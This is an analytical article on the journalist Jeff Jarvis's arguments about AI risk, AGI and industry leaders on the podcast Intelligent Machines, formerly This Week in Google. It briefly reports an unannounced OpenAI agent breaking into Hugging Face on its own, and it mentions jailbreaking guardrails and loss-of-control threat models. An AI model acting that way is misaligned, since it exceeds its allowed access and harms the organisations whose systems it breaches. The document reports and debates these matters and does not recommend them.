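# Jeff Jarvis on AI in This Week in Google and Intelligent Machines

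## The programme, its hosts and the terms they use

Jeff Jarvis is an American journalist, journalism professor and historian of print. Since August 2009 he has co-hosted a weekly podcast with Leo Laporte, the broadcaster who founded the podcast network TWiT. The podcast began as *This Week in Google* and became *Intelligent Machines* in early 2025. It now covers artificial intelligence. On air Jarvis often disagrees with the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and with the heads of AI companies who warn that it might.

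The podcast shows more of Jarvis's thinking than a column or a single interview, which would capture his views on one day. The same few people return to the same questions nearly every week as the technology changes, and somebody is usually there to object. Laporte and his co-hosts recorded episode 884 on 19 August 2026, according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 884 transcript* (2026). That is about one episode a week for seventeen years. The talk is loose, full of jokes and interruptions. Jarvis's books and blog show what he says when he has time to choose his words.

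### From Google to AI

In 2009 TWiT had programmes about Apple and Windows but none about Google or cloud computing, so it started *This Week in Google*. The first hosts were Laporte, Gina Trapani and Jarvis, according to TWiT's page for *Intelligent Machines*. Trapani left in 2015 to work on other projects. Stacey Higginbotham replaced her from May 2016 until August 2023, and Paris Martineau, an investigative journalist, joined in October 2023. Only Laporte and Jarvis have been hosts for the whole run.

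The programme first covered AI as news about Google. In June 2022 a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's AI systems had become sentient, and the panel discussed the claim in episode 668. The title of the network's clip, TWiT's *Why Google AI Isn't Sentient* (2022), strongly suggests that the panel rejected it.

ChatGPT was a week old at the time of episode 693, on 7 December 2022. TWiT's rundown for the episode, *The Best Part is the Grease* (2022), lists about thirty stories, five of them about the chatbot. The others include illicit bedrooms at Twitter's headquarters, an investigation of animal abuse at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, TikTok's clips of the year and an update to Google's laptop software. Laporte tried out ChatGPT during the programme. The panel was impressed by some of the results and found faults in others, which gave the evening's clip its title,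 TWiT's *ChatGPT is Impressive... But Not Perfect* (2022).

By the following spring, the programme had begun to shift towards AI. In TWiT's *This Week in Google 710 transcript* (2023), Mikah Sargent, who hosted the episode on 5 April, says it will cover Google's cost-cutting, then lawmakers and social media, and then "quite a few conversations about artificial intelligence". The programme still included its regular list of changes to Google products. In November of that year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a rival of Google, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. TWiT's *Competitive Pantomime* (2023), episode 743 of 22 November, lists an "OpenAI deep dive" first in its rundown.

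The hosts had turned to AI before the programme was renamed. In episode 805 (5 February 2025), the first under the new title, Laporte said that they had performed "a little Google ectomy" and found that they had been talking about AI for a couple of years anyway (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 805 transcript*, 2025).

Laporte gave two reasons for making the change official. The first was AI's importance. He called it probably the biggest thing in technology since the internet or the personal computer, then went further and compared it to the industrial revolution or the printing press, acknowledging Jarvis, who likes the last comparison. The second was that AI is hard to follow, and Laporte thought even people who work on it sometimes find it puzzling. Each episode would therefore start with an expert of some kind and go on to the week's AI news, after which "everything will descend into chaos"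 and the old show would resume. The network's announcement, TWiT's *Introducing Intelligent Machines*, gives a simpler reason, that the hosts were no longer talking only about Google.

Laporte kept "AI" out of the title because he wanted room for more than chatbots. The phrase he chose comes from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. Kurzweil was a guest in 2025, and Laporte replayed the interview on New Year's Eve in episode 851. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Laporte looks back on the change, recalls that Martineau and Jarvis "were all in", and calls Jarvis the show's "heart and soul".

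The programme has kept its guest-first format, which regularly puts Jarvis opposite somebody who builds, sells or campaigns about AI. The first guest was Zack Kass, who ran the commercial side of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 and now advises companies and governments. Later guests include Steve Yegge, who wrote an add-on for the coding tool Claude Code, in February 2026, and Dan O'Dowd, whose Dawn Project campaigns for safer software and against Elon Musk's software, in August 2026.

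### Jarvis's work outside the programme

Jarvis worked in newspapers and magazines before making a second career of teaching journalism. WNYC's *The Tech that Created Mass Media*, the page for a radio interview of 12 October 2026, lists him as a visiting professor at Stony Brook University, a fellow at Montclair State University's Center for Cooperative Media, and an emeritus professor at the City University of New York's journalism school. He also co-hosts a second podcast, *AI Inside*. According to TWiT's *Jeff Jarvis*, he has written the blog BuzzMachine since 2001. Some of his most considered writing on AI appears there.

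Three of his books are relevant to how he talks about AI, including *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), a history of the age of print. According to Garamond Agency's summary, the book argues that print gave rise to the idea of the mass, as in mass media, mass markets and mass politics, and that this history has lessons for whatever follows print. The subtitle of *The Web We Weave* (2024) calls on readers to reclaim the internet from "moguls, misanthropes, and moral panic", and Jarvis has extended his criticism of moguls and moral panic to AI.

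*Hot Type*, which Bloomsbury published on 20 August 2026, tells the story of the Linotype, the machine that mechanised typesetting in the late nineteenth century. Some people at the time regarded it as a thinking machine, according to Seminary Co-op's *Hot Type* (2026). It helped newspapers, books and magazines multiply rapidly, and it cost Mark Twain his fortune. In *Hot Type*, Jarvis (2026) links the tycoons of steam and steel in Twain's day to today's "barons of bits and AI". He makes similar comparisons on the podcast, where he tends to look for a precedent when someone claims that AI has none.

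### The words in dispute

Much of the argument on the programme is about vocabulary. In episode 805 Jarvis described to Kass the four camps in *Superagency*, the new book by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Doomers think AI will destroy us all. Gloomers point to harms such as damage to the environment. Zoomers want to go as fast as possible. Bloomers see grounds for concern and for some controls but expect great benefits. Hoffman counts himself a bloomer. Jarvis asked Kass to choose between zoomer and bloomer.

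Kass disliked the question. He complained that Hoffman "puts himself exactly where everyone would want to be", and said that only a psychopathic zoomer would disregard humanity. But he had already agreed that *accelerationist* was a fair label for him. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible because they expect its benefits to outweigh its harms. Kass argued from history that technology has repeatedly made life better and that people find a countermeasure for each new danger. Even so, he allowed that "there should be some policy". Laporte said that he was sometimes a doomer and sometimes "a psychotic zoomer". The four labels cover the range of opinion fairly well, though few of the people on the programme fit consistently under one.

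*Doomer* is the label that causes the most confusion. It ordinarily means a person who thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity or permanently strip it of control. Jarvis uses it to criticise AI company leaders who issue such warnings while they continue building. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, a *Politico* headline used "AI doomers" for the safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates who had campaigned against the AI companies. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) objected that *Politico* had it backwards, because he uses the term for people inside the industry who say that their own technology could doom humankind and conclude that they should control it. Hoffman's scheme sorts people by what they expect from AI, while Jarvis also considers who is speaking and what they stand to gain. He therefore doesn't give a worried parent and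 a worried chief executive the same label, even if they make the same forecast.

People often express a forecast of that kind as a number. *p(doom)*, written in the notation of probability theory, is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Jarvis told Kass that he did not "buy" it.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. When Laporte read out a passage from Kass's forthcoming book that promised great things from AGI, Jarvis asked for a definition, because "nobody really ever defines it". Kass conceded that the term was "clearly a marketing term" and wished he had kept it out of the book. When pressed, he defined it as "human intellectual equivalence" and said he thought AI was probably there already. Jarvis disagreed. He cited Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher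 who doubts that current systems will soon match even a cat, and said that a machine does not have human intelligence until it knows that a ball that falls off a table is still a ball.

Mike Elgan, a technology journalist standing in for Martineau, had a different problem with the term. He said AI already beats people at many tasks and does far worse than people at many others, and there is no sensible way to average the two. Kurzweil, in the interview that Laporte replayed in episode 851, set a much higher bar than Kass had. He said a single system must equal the experts in every field at once, which he expects by 2029. By Kass's definition AGI had more or less arrived in early 2025, while by Kurzweil's it was still four years away. Both guests call themselves hopeful about AGI, but they meant different things by it, which lends some support to Jarvis's complaint.

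*AI safety* has two main meanings: preventing present harms to users and the public, and preventing catastrophe from very capable AI. Both came up in episode 805. Laporte used "safety" to describe several chatbots' refusal to discuss a voting proposal in Mexico. A little earlier, he had asked Kass about jailbreaking, or tricking a model past its restrictions, and wondered what would happen if somebody used a jailbroken AI to make a toxin with no cure. In the same conversation, Jarvis complained that the doomers had "kind of ruined the definition of the word" by exaggerating.

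Jarvis widens that complaint in the glossary, where he argues that AI executives and the public mean different things by the same words, among them "safety", "regulation" and "future", and that the executives intend to confuse people. His main example is the *Politico* headline. It shows that the two groups use the words differently, but it is poor evidence that anyone planned this.

*TESCREAL* is an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made up for a group of ideas which they treat as one bundle. The letters stand for:

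- transhumanism, the use of technology to improve the human body and mind;
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic strand of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a "singularity", which Kurzweil dates to 2045 and describes as people merging with AI and becoming a million times smarter;
- cosmism, which looks forward to human or machine life spreading through the universe;
- rationalism, here a modern movement that aims to train people to reason better;
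- effective altruism, which directs money and effort to wherever they will do the most good;
- longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Jarvis uses the glossary to attack these ideas, and he defines them in hostile terms. He says longtermism implies that present injustice and disease matter little compared with anything that might hinder the happiness of vast numbers of people not yet born. That is much stronger than the definition above, which allows someone to care very much about the far future and still pay for mosquito nets. Yet *Intelligent Machines* owes its name to the best-known proponent of the singularity.

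A company that releases a model with *open weights* publishes its parameters, the numbers the model acquired in training, so that others can download the model and run it. Speakers on the programme usually call this "open source". The subject came up in episode 805 because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its model R1 this way. Kass called the model a win for everyone but said the DeepSeek app, which sends users' data to China, was a danger to national security. Jarvis thought that even the hype around R1 had done some good, since it spurred competition and cast doubt on the American belief that AI must be huge and expensive to be the best.

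An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Laporte opened episode 880, on 22 July 2026, by reporting that an unannounced OpenAI system had on its own broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "It's starting to get weird," he said, according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript* (2026).

### How far to trust the transcripts

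Most of the evidence for what Jarvis has said on air comes from machine-generated transcripts published by TWiT. The network warns at the top of each that it may not be word for word, and some names and numbers are wrong. Yann LeCun appears as "John LeCun", and Paris Martineau, in Laporte's introduction to episode 880, as "ParaSmart knows here". In the replayed interview, Kurzweil, speaking in 2025, seems to predict AGI "by 2020", but the rest of the conversation makes clear that he said 2029.

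Errors about who is speaking are harder to spot than slips like these, and they do more damage. In the transcript of episode 805, Laporte appears to say of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that "we had just released" it. Laporte never worked at OpenAI; the words are Kass's, and they appear again under Kass's name in the next line. Elgan seems to address a question to himself. Jarvis is credited with a line about humanity having "crawled out of caves once", which Kass had spoken a moment before. Only the joke that follows, about wanting to go back in, is likely to be Jarvis's.

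Some quotable lines may be credited to the wrong speaker, and only the audio can settle these cases. "AI safety is an illusion" appears under Kass's name in the same transcript, but Laporte's line just before it breaks off mid-sentence, and these words would complete it. Later, a speaker predicts that listeners will hear the argument about AGI for months and years, until AI is provably here and Jarvis has to admit that he was wrong. TWiT credits this to Elgan, but he was a substitute for one evening, and the remark sounds more like the regular host.

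All these misattributions occur where people interrupt or talk over one another. Long speeches are therefore more reliably attributed than interjections, especially when another speaker replies to the person by name. The time codes for episode 805 match the recording with advertisements, while those for episode 884 match the one without. TWiT has also put the new name on old episodes, so the ChatGPT programme of December 2022 now appears as *Intelligent Machines* 693. Some of its biographies are out of date. The programme's page still places Martineau at *The Information*, although Laporte introduced her in February 2026 as a reporter for *Consumer Reports*, according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 856 transcript* (2026). The network's page on Jarvis still lists *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* as forthcoming.

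## Jarvis's case against predictions of AI catastrophe

Jarvis gave the shortest version of his case about twenty minutes into episode 805, just after Zack Kass said that anyone who expects the world to get much worse must prove why. Jarvis answered that this was his reason for rejecting p(doom), which he called "an egotistical effort by certain AI boys" to boast that they could destroy mankind. He said mankind is smarter than that and will figure it out. The attribution to Jarvis is safer than most in TWiT's transcript because Kass replies that he totally agrees and Jarvis also uses the phrase "AI boys" in writing.

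In this remark, Jarvis claims that vanity drives the predictions and that people will cope. In other episodes and on his blog, he adds that nobody can foresee every misuse of a general tool, that people who warn of extinction have taken over the word "safety", and that the fear comes from a set of bad philosophies. If true, some of these claims would make catastrophe less likely, while others would show only that the wrong people are leading the discussion.

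### Vanity as a motive

Jarvis had made the charge of vanity at greater length in "Demote the doomsters", a BuzzMachine post that appears in *Posts about ai*. He was responding to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in its final form on 20 May 2024. The paper warns that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems. Jarvis saw such warnings as a sales pitch, which he parodied as a boast of world-destroying power followed by a request for investors' money and for permission to "write the laws that will govern what I do".

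That is a reasonable suspicion about a chief executive, sincere or not, but it fits the *Science* paper badly. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it as university researchers in Montreal and Toronto. Three of the first eleven authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and another is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose presence puzzled Jarvis. Jarvis blamed the "male, white, and wealthy" ego for much of the talk about AI safety, but Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield, who also signed, are women. Some of these people may be vain, but they had no obvious product to advertise by saying that AI might kill everyone.

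The test of motive also applies to Kass, who agreed with Jarvis. Kass sells advice on AI, and the subtitle of his forthcoming book promised "the expansion of human potential". A forecast of abundance flatters AI's builders at least as much as a forecast of doom, and it sells better. Jarvis mocks the industry's grander promises elsewhere, but he did not challenge this one beyond asking a question about definitions.

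### Misuse that nobody can foresee

When Laporte asked about a jailbroken AI and an incurable toxin, Jarvis apparently replied that nobody can anticipate every bad thing a human being can imagine. The transcript's speaker labels go wrong a few seconds later, but "Demote the doomsters" contains the same argument, so it is certainly his. He argues that people can ask a general machine to do anything, so its bad uses are endless, and a guardrail stops only the ones its designers thought of. He concludes that the search for failsafe guardrails is futile, because "there are too many fools among us". He points out that Gutenberg could not have designed movable type that blocked propaganda or incitement to witch hunts.

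From this Jarvis concludes that users should generally be responsible for AI's output. After testifying to a Senate subcommittee in January 2024, he recounted how early authorities beheaded and burned printers for what came off their presses, then held booksellers responsible, and only later settled on authors. He allowed an exception in the case of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who passed on legal citations invented by Google's chatbot Bard. Google had put Bard next to its search engine, which may have led Cohen to expect reliable results, so Jarvis thought the company could be at fault. He also warned that making developers liable for every use would favour the rich companies that can afford the insurance.

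This is a strong argument about guardrails, and Laporte had just reported that people had jailbroken every AI then available. But it doesn't answer Laporte's question. If every guardrail can be bypassed and somebody wants the toxin, the danger is greater than it would be if guardrails worked. Jarvis himself introduces the point in his post as "the actual bad news". An imperfect guardrail can also be useful, because if it stops most would-be poisoners, the police have fewer to find.

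Kass supplied the reassurance that Jarvis's argument lacks. He said that banks have learned to stop attacks and that somebody will find an antidote to each new toxin. Mike Elgan objected that somebody will do so only if there is an incentive. He said social media companies could make their products less addictive, but addiction is not a problem for *them*. Kass answered that an observer of America in 1950 would have expected everyone to die of alcohol poisoning, yet young people now drink less, whatever the alcohol companies want. That is a fair reply about habits, which people can take decades to correct, but a toxin may not allow that much time.

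### The precedent of print

Jarvis bases his own confidence on the history of printing. He explained why in an interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast at its AI Governance Summit, soon after *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* came out in 2023. Gutenberg, who printed his Bible in about 1454, was only trying to automate the work of scribes, and for the next fifty years printed books mostly imitated manuscripts. Page numbers and title pages arrived around 1500, and the essay, the modern novel and the newspaper around 1600. By then print was so ordinary that people no longer thought of it as a technology. Counting from the first commercial web browser, Jarvis placed the present at the equivalent of about 1480.

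He concludes from this that inventors don't know what they have made. In episode 837, on 17 September 2025, he told the designer Nick Foster that the inventor of the amplifier "had no idea what he had", and that years passed before anyone understood what broadcast radio would be (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 837 transcript* (2025)). In his view, the choices people made along the way mattered more than the device, so he objects to technological determinism, the belief that a technology determines its own effects. He asked Foster what responsibility AI's users now have.

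Jarvis also concludes from the history of printing that institutions catch up with new technology. In 1470 the translator Niccolò Perotti, appalled by a shoddy edition of Pliny, asked the Pope to appoint a scholar to check texts before printing. Historians have called this the first demand for press censorship, but Jarvis sees it as an early call for editors and publishers, which society eventually produced. He argues that people tend to become alarmed before institutions adapt, and about the wrong thing. In episode 761, on 27 March 2024, he made the same complaint about Jonathan Haidt's case against smartphones, calling it "moral panic" and objecting that suicide rates among boys were much higher in 1990, before the phones existed (TWiT's *This Week in Google 761 Transcript* (2024)).

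The Knight First Amendment Institute's academic essay *AI as Normal Technology* would support Jarvis's argument here. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from making products, and both from the slower process of people and firms adopting those products. According to the essay, adoption is slow in areas where mistakes are dangerous. If so, society has time to build the equivalents of editors and publishers before AI runs anything vital.

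Jarvis's own chronology reveals a problem with this precedent. He told his interviewer that between Luther and the newspaper, "we went through a Thirty Years' War and other problems along the way". That war killed millions. Print was hardly its only cause, but if the war belongs in this story at all, the people who adapted to print were the survivors and their descendants. The precedent shows that a society can recover from a terrible shock and later be glad of the technology, but the dispute over AI is about a shock that would leave no survivors.

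His two lessons also conflict. If nobody in 1480 could have known what print would do, then nobody today can know that AI will be survivable. That ignorance is as good a reason to distrust "we'll figure this out" as it is to distrust a precise p(doom). Jarvis is more careful about the comparison in the interview than on air, and says there that history does not repeat itself.

The comparison with the printing press has a further difficulty, because a press prints only what somebody sets in it. People who fear extinction discuss AI as a potentially autonomous agent that might seek power and seize critical infrastructure, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's review of the assumptions behind such fears. Jarvis rejects the assumption of autonomy. "It's that we can be dangerous with it," he said at the summit, and in "Demote the doomsters" he complains that the *Science* paper dwells on the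 technology instead of on what people do with it. In a later post he praises Yann LeCun for the "more mature view" that even intelligent machines can be unplugged. LeCun also thinks that builders can limit a system's power by making it good at one kind of task.

Pulling the plug works only if someone notices in time and controls every computer the system is running on. Slow adoption also doesn't help much with a system that acts outside the organisation that adopted it. Nobody at Hugging Face decided to let OpenAI's agents in before the break-in of July 2026. That incident was very far from extinction, but it means that misuse by people is no longer the only thing to guard against, and the comparison with Gutenberg is little help with the other dangers.

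### The burden of proof

Kass's claim about the burden of proof depends on the same comparison. He argued that people crawled out of caves and that today is the best day ever to be born, so a pessimist has to explain why such a long record of progress should suddenly reverse. He invited Jarvis to have him back and shame him if something went terribly wrong.

The principle works well for familiar kinds of danger. Someone who claims that this year's novels will ruin the young, for example, has to explain how they differ from earlier novels. But if AI differs from earlier inventions by acting without a person's direction, then those inventions are weak evidence about it, and the dispute is about whether it does differ in this way. A record of survival is also the only kind anyone could consult, because an extinct species can't look back over its history.

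In episode 837 Foster described what he calls "numeric fiction". When the solid line on a chart turns into a dotted one, he said, "it ceases to be data and it becomes a story". He was talking about corporate forecasts, but p(doom) and Kass's rising line from the caves are also clear examples. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against p(doom) on the grounds that experts consistently overestimate the risks in their own field and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. The post allows that forecasts of one to five years may be reasonable.

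The burden of proof also depends on the decision being made. Regulators require a drug company to show that its medicine is safe enough to sell, rather than requiring patients to show that it is deadly. Anyone who wants to close every AI laboratory should have to give strong reasons, and so should anyone who wants to release a system that its own developers say they may not be able to control. Kass's rule puts the whole burden on one side, and Jarvis accepted it without argument.

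### The fight over "safety"

Just before the exchange on p(doom), Jarvis asked Kass, a former OpenAI insider, where he stood in the company's internal culture on doom and safety. Kass responded by discussing the burden of proof and never described the culture.

In "Demote the doomsters" Jarvis lists the present harms that he thinks "safety" should cover, drawing on *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors. These harms include biased output, fraud by machines that pass for human, harm to the workers who clean training data, and damage to the environment. He accuses the *Science* authors of glossing over these harms to warn of doom, and criticizes reporters who covered departures from OpenAI's "safety" team without asking what the team meant by the word.

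Others have made the same complaint. When the British government held its first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, pointed to people who had lost state benefits because of automated errors and refugees who had been denied asylum because of mistranslations. She argued that the summit's idea of safety did not cover these people. Jecker (2024) argues that extinction grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats, including the unfair sharing of AI's risks and benefits.

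The charge is only partly true of the *Science* paper. The press release, Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, lists social injustice, cybercrime, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance among the dangers, but omits data workers and the environment. It calls loss of control perhaps the biggest danger. In survey experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries. Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the claim that such talk distracts the public from present harms, though it could still distract ministers and funders.

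In the glossary of November 2026, Jarvis goes further and charges that the confusion is deliberate. A guest on Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* made a similar point about "regulation", arguing that when OpenAI said it would love regulation, it wanted rules that would entrench its dominance. *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes a more general pattern, in which terms such as "alignment" and "agent" carry both a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one.

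Words also change meaning without anybody planning it. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a safety researcher recalls a colleague who said they did "alignment" and "not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, offers a milder explanation than Jarvis's. It says that one camp speaks of safety and another of ethics or integrity, and that a reader can learn something about their motives from the choice, which is useful even if nobody set out to deceive.

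### The glossary and TESCREAL

In "Demote the doomsters", Jarvis had already told readers to look up TESCREAL, whose "faux philosophies" he said guided the doomsters. The glossary covers the ideas one at a time, contrasting what the public means by a word with what "AI cultists" mean by it.

Jarvis contrasts what several words mean to the public with what they mean to the people he calls cultists. He begins with the future, which for most people stretches to the next election or perhaps the next generation, but for the cultists belongs to 10<sup>54</sup> human beings yet to come. The public takes "human" to mean "us", while the cultists mean people with chips in their heads, then humanoid robots, then minds uploaded to machines. Where the public takes "environment" to mean the Earth, the cultists mean a universe for those machines to colonise, which is how Jarvis explains Elon Musk's interest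 in Mars. "Altruism" ordinarily means generosity, but the cultists use it as an argument for giving the altruists more money to invest in superintelligence. Jarvis translates "doom" for the public as "'Bye, all", and for the cultists as a machine that follows its instructions until it has turned everything into paperclips, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The entries are more closely connected than their tone suggests. The figure of 10<sup>54</sup> comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, where it counts years of life, not people, and the lives are those of simulated minds. So Jarvis has the unit wrong but is right that the number depends on treating software as human. Someone who accepts that premise may well regard a future without biological people as a success. That view is disturbing to find in the background of a safety debate, and Jarvis is entitled to point it out.

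Jarvis is less reliable about the people involved. He writes that Oxford ousted Bostrom, along with the Future of Humanity Institute that Bostrom directed, when racist emails came to light. The email at issue dates from the 1990s, and Bostrom published it himself in January 2023, with an apology, because he expected somebody else to release it. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty had already frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, the institute closed in April 2024, and Bostrom then left the university. The scandal may have made it easier to close the institute, but the dispute with the faculty began before it.

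Jarvis describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer he calls doomerism's "primary prophet", even less accurately. He writes that Yudkowsky wants all AI stopped until we are ready, or else destroyed "with thermonuclear weapons so the remaining humans can learn their lesson". In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and said he might exempt systems trained only for biology. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb an illegal data centre from the air, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. His proposal was extreme, and may well frighten readers, but he did not propose attacking AI with nuclear weapons or teaching the survivors a lesson.

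Suppose, though, that Jarvis were right about every biography. The origin of a belief matters when someone asks to be believed on authority, so an outsider should discount a forecast if the forecaster's circle rewards alarming ones. It doesn't matter in the same way when the outsider can check the argument. The argument for catastrophe rests on three premises, which are that developers may build systems more capable than people, that such systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people may then fail to stop them. None of these premises involves Mars, uploaded minds or the year 10,000. People also don't need longtermism to object to extinction, which would kill everyone now alive. The TESCREAL critique is strongest at a later step, where the philosophies become important because someone uses the vast number of future lives to argue that even a tiny risk of extinction outweighs malaria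 or injustice today.

People who take the risk seriously also complain that critics lump them together. The safety researcher in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* jokes that AI ethicists and accelerationists each mistake safety people for members of the other camp. A reader replying to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write, objected to the idea of a single doomer movement. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, likewise describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, whereas Jarvis divides the debate into cultists and "us".

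The glossary gives them some support. Jarvis's definition of a doomer fits only people who warn of catastrophe while running the companies that might cause it. It leaves out Yudkowsky, whom Jarvis treats as the chief doomer, because Yudkowsky has no AI of his own to control and wants nobody to build it.

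## Sam Altman and other AI company leaders

By the autumn of 2024, Jarvis regarded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mainly as a good fundraiser. Two years later, he had broadened his criticism to the industry's leaders as a group, accusing them of frightening the public to take control of the technology. The record of his comments in between is uneven, and it starts with a crisis on which his opinion is hard to determine.

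### The board crisis of 2023

On 8 November 2023 the programme's rundown included a story about academics who thought chief executives like Altman had too much unilateral control over AI, according to TWiT's *The Whole Muffin* (2023). Nine days later OpenAI's board dismissed him, in what CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) calls "a surprise coup". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists the board's six members as three employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist) and three outsiders (Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley). Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement. The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and explained little more. More than 700 employees supported him, Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman returned within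 days.

Jarvis, Laporte, Martineau and Ant Pruitt discussed this in episode 743, according to TWiT's *Altman's Whiplash Weekend*. The network's notes call the main item Martineau's "deep dive". A week later, TWiT's *Giant Red Ties* (2023), the rundown for episode 744, included a report that OpenAI had made a breakthrough shortly before the firing, "stoking excitement and concern". The notes list articles, not remarks, so they don't show which side Jarvis took. In episode 805, fourteen months later, he called the affair a "kerfuffle" while asking Zack Kass about safety at OpenAI.

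That is a light word for an event that complicates his argument. Jarvis treats effective altruism, talk of doom and the ambition of company bosses as parts of one package, but in November 2023 two directors with ties to effective altruism helped to remove Altman, the industry's most successful fundraiser, who then got his job back. The board never said it had acted out of fear of catastrophe, so this was not a clear case of doomers trying to stop OpenAI. It does show that people from the circle Jarvis criticises can oppose a company's leader. Altman's return also supports Jarvis's worry about who controls AI, because it shows how little a non-profit board could do once the staff and the main investor wanted the leader back.

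### The man who raises money

Episode 788, in October 2024, is much better documented. OpenAI had just closed a funding round that valued it at $157 billion. Martineau was away, and the guests were Emily Dreibelbis of *PC Magazine* and Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who had just published 8,000 words arguing that OpenAI was a bad business. In TWiT's *This Week in Google 788 transcript*, Laporte said that Altman was not really a technical guy. "Of the worst variety," Jarvis replied. "He raises money." Zitron then called Altman a con artist, and later "a carnival barker". TWiT also credits Jarvis with a cruder insult, but the same line continues with a comment about the two guests outdoing each other, so someone else probably said at least part of it.

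Zitron said OpenAI would lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. Only $1 billion came from businesses paying to build on its models, which he took as a sign that the market was small. The rest came from subscriptions to a chatbot much like its free competitors. Laporte agreed that it was a bad business but defended the bet, arguing that the investors were rich, the money was theirs to lose, and AGI would change everything if it came. Dreibelbis said she kept a document listing her reasons for disliking Altman, but she wanted to understand why people had invested, and pointed to the rapid growth in users.

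OpenAI was then a profit-making company under a non-profit, and Jarvis couldn't see what its investors had bought. He asked how it would convert to an ordinary company, and whether Altman would set up classes of stock that gave him more votes than his rumoured 7% stake. Zitron explained that investors were getting a slice of future profits, which would turn into a loan at 9% interest if the conversion did not happen within two years. Jarvis was asking about power as much as money, and this was a better question than whether Altman was a fraud because it would matter even if Altman were honest.

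A few minutes later he called AGI "the worst flim-flam BS of all". But he did not use every piece of news against Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had just left, and Dreibelbis thought it telling that she left before a conversion that could have made her rich. Jarvis said *The Information* had listed the reasons for the various departures, which differed and included office politics and pay.

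Zitron thought a collapse was "kind of inevitable" and that the new money would postpone it by a few quarters. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A low opinion of Altman's salesmanship was therefore a poor guide to whether he would find buyers.

### Karen Hao's account

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and later wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical history of the company. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 835 Transcript* (2025), she recalls asking Brockman why the company was spending billions to build AGI. She didn't follow his answer and asked him to rephrase it. He was silent for about ten seconds, until Sutskever took over.

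Jarvis found a similar scene in Hao's book revealing. He considered whether the founders had simply not had media training yet, but rejected that explanation. "I think they really were confused about what they were doing together," he said. He asked whether people in the AI "cult, depending on how you look at it" shared a definition of AGI or read their own views into the term. Hao said that most would agree it means human-level intelligence in machines, but that science has not settled what human intelligence is. Without a settled definition, rival camps inside OpenAI had relied on their own beliefs and then fought over them.

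When Jarvis asked what she made of the three leaders, Hao called Altman "a politician". Laporte said Altman came off as "kind of skeezy" in the book. Hao described him as a gifted persuader who tells different people different things, so that some become devoted to him and others conclude that he has manipulated them. That fits the board's complaint about his candour quite well. Jarvis then asked which of the three a friend should work for. Hao chose Sutskever. She said Altman was a terrible manager who describes himself as a visionary who leaves the running of things to others.

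Hao's account gives some support to Jarvis's view that ego drives these people. She had once believed that OpenAI began as an idealistic non-profit and that money changed it. By 2025 she thought the founders had wanted from the start to look like "the good guys" and to get there first. But her account is hard to reconcile with the claim in Jarvis's glossary of November 2026 that AI leaders *intend* to confuse the public. Hao thought the founders stumbled because they had only explained themselves to people who already shared their vocabulary. People like that can mislead outsiders without trying to. Jarvis's own word in 2025 was "confused", and he has not explained why he later described the confusion as intentional.

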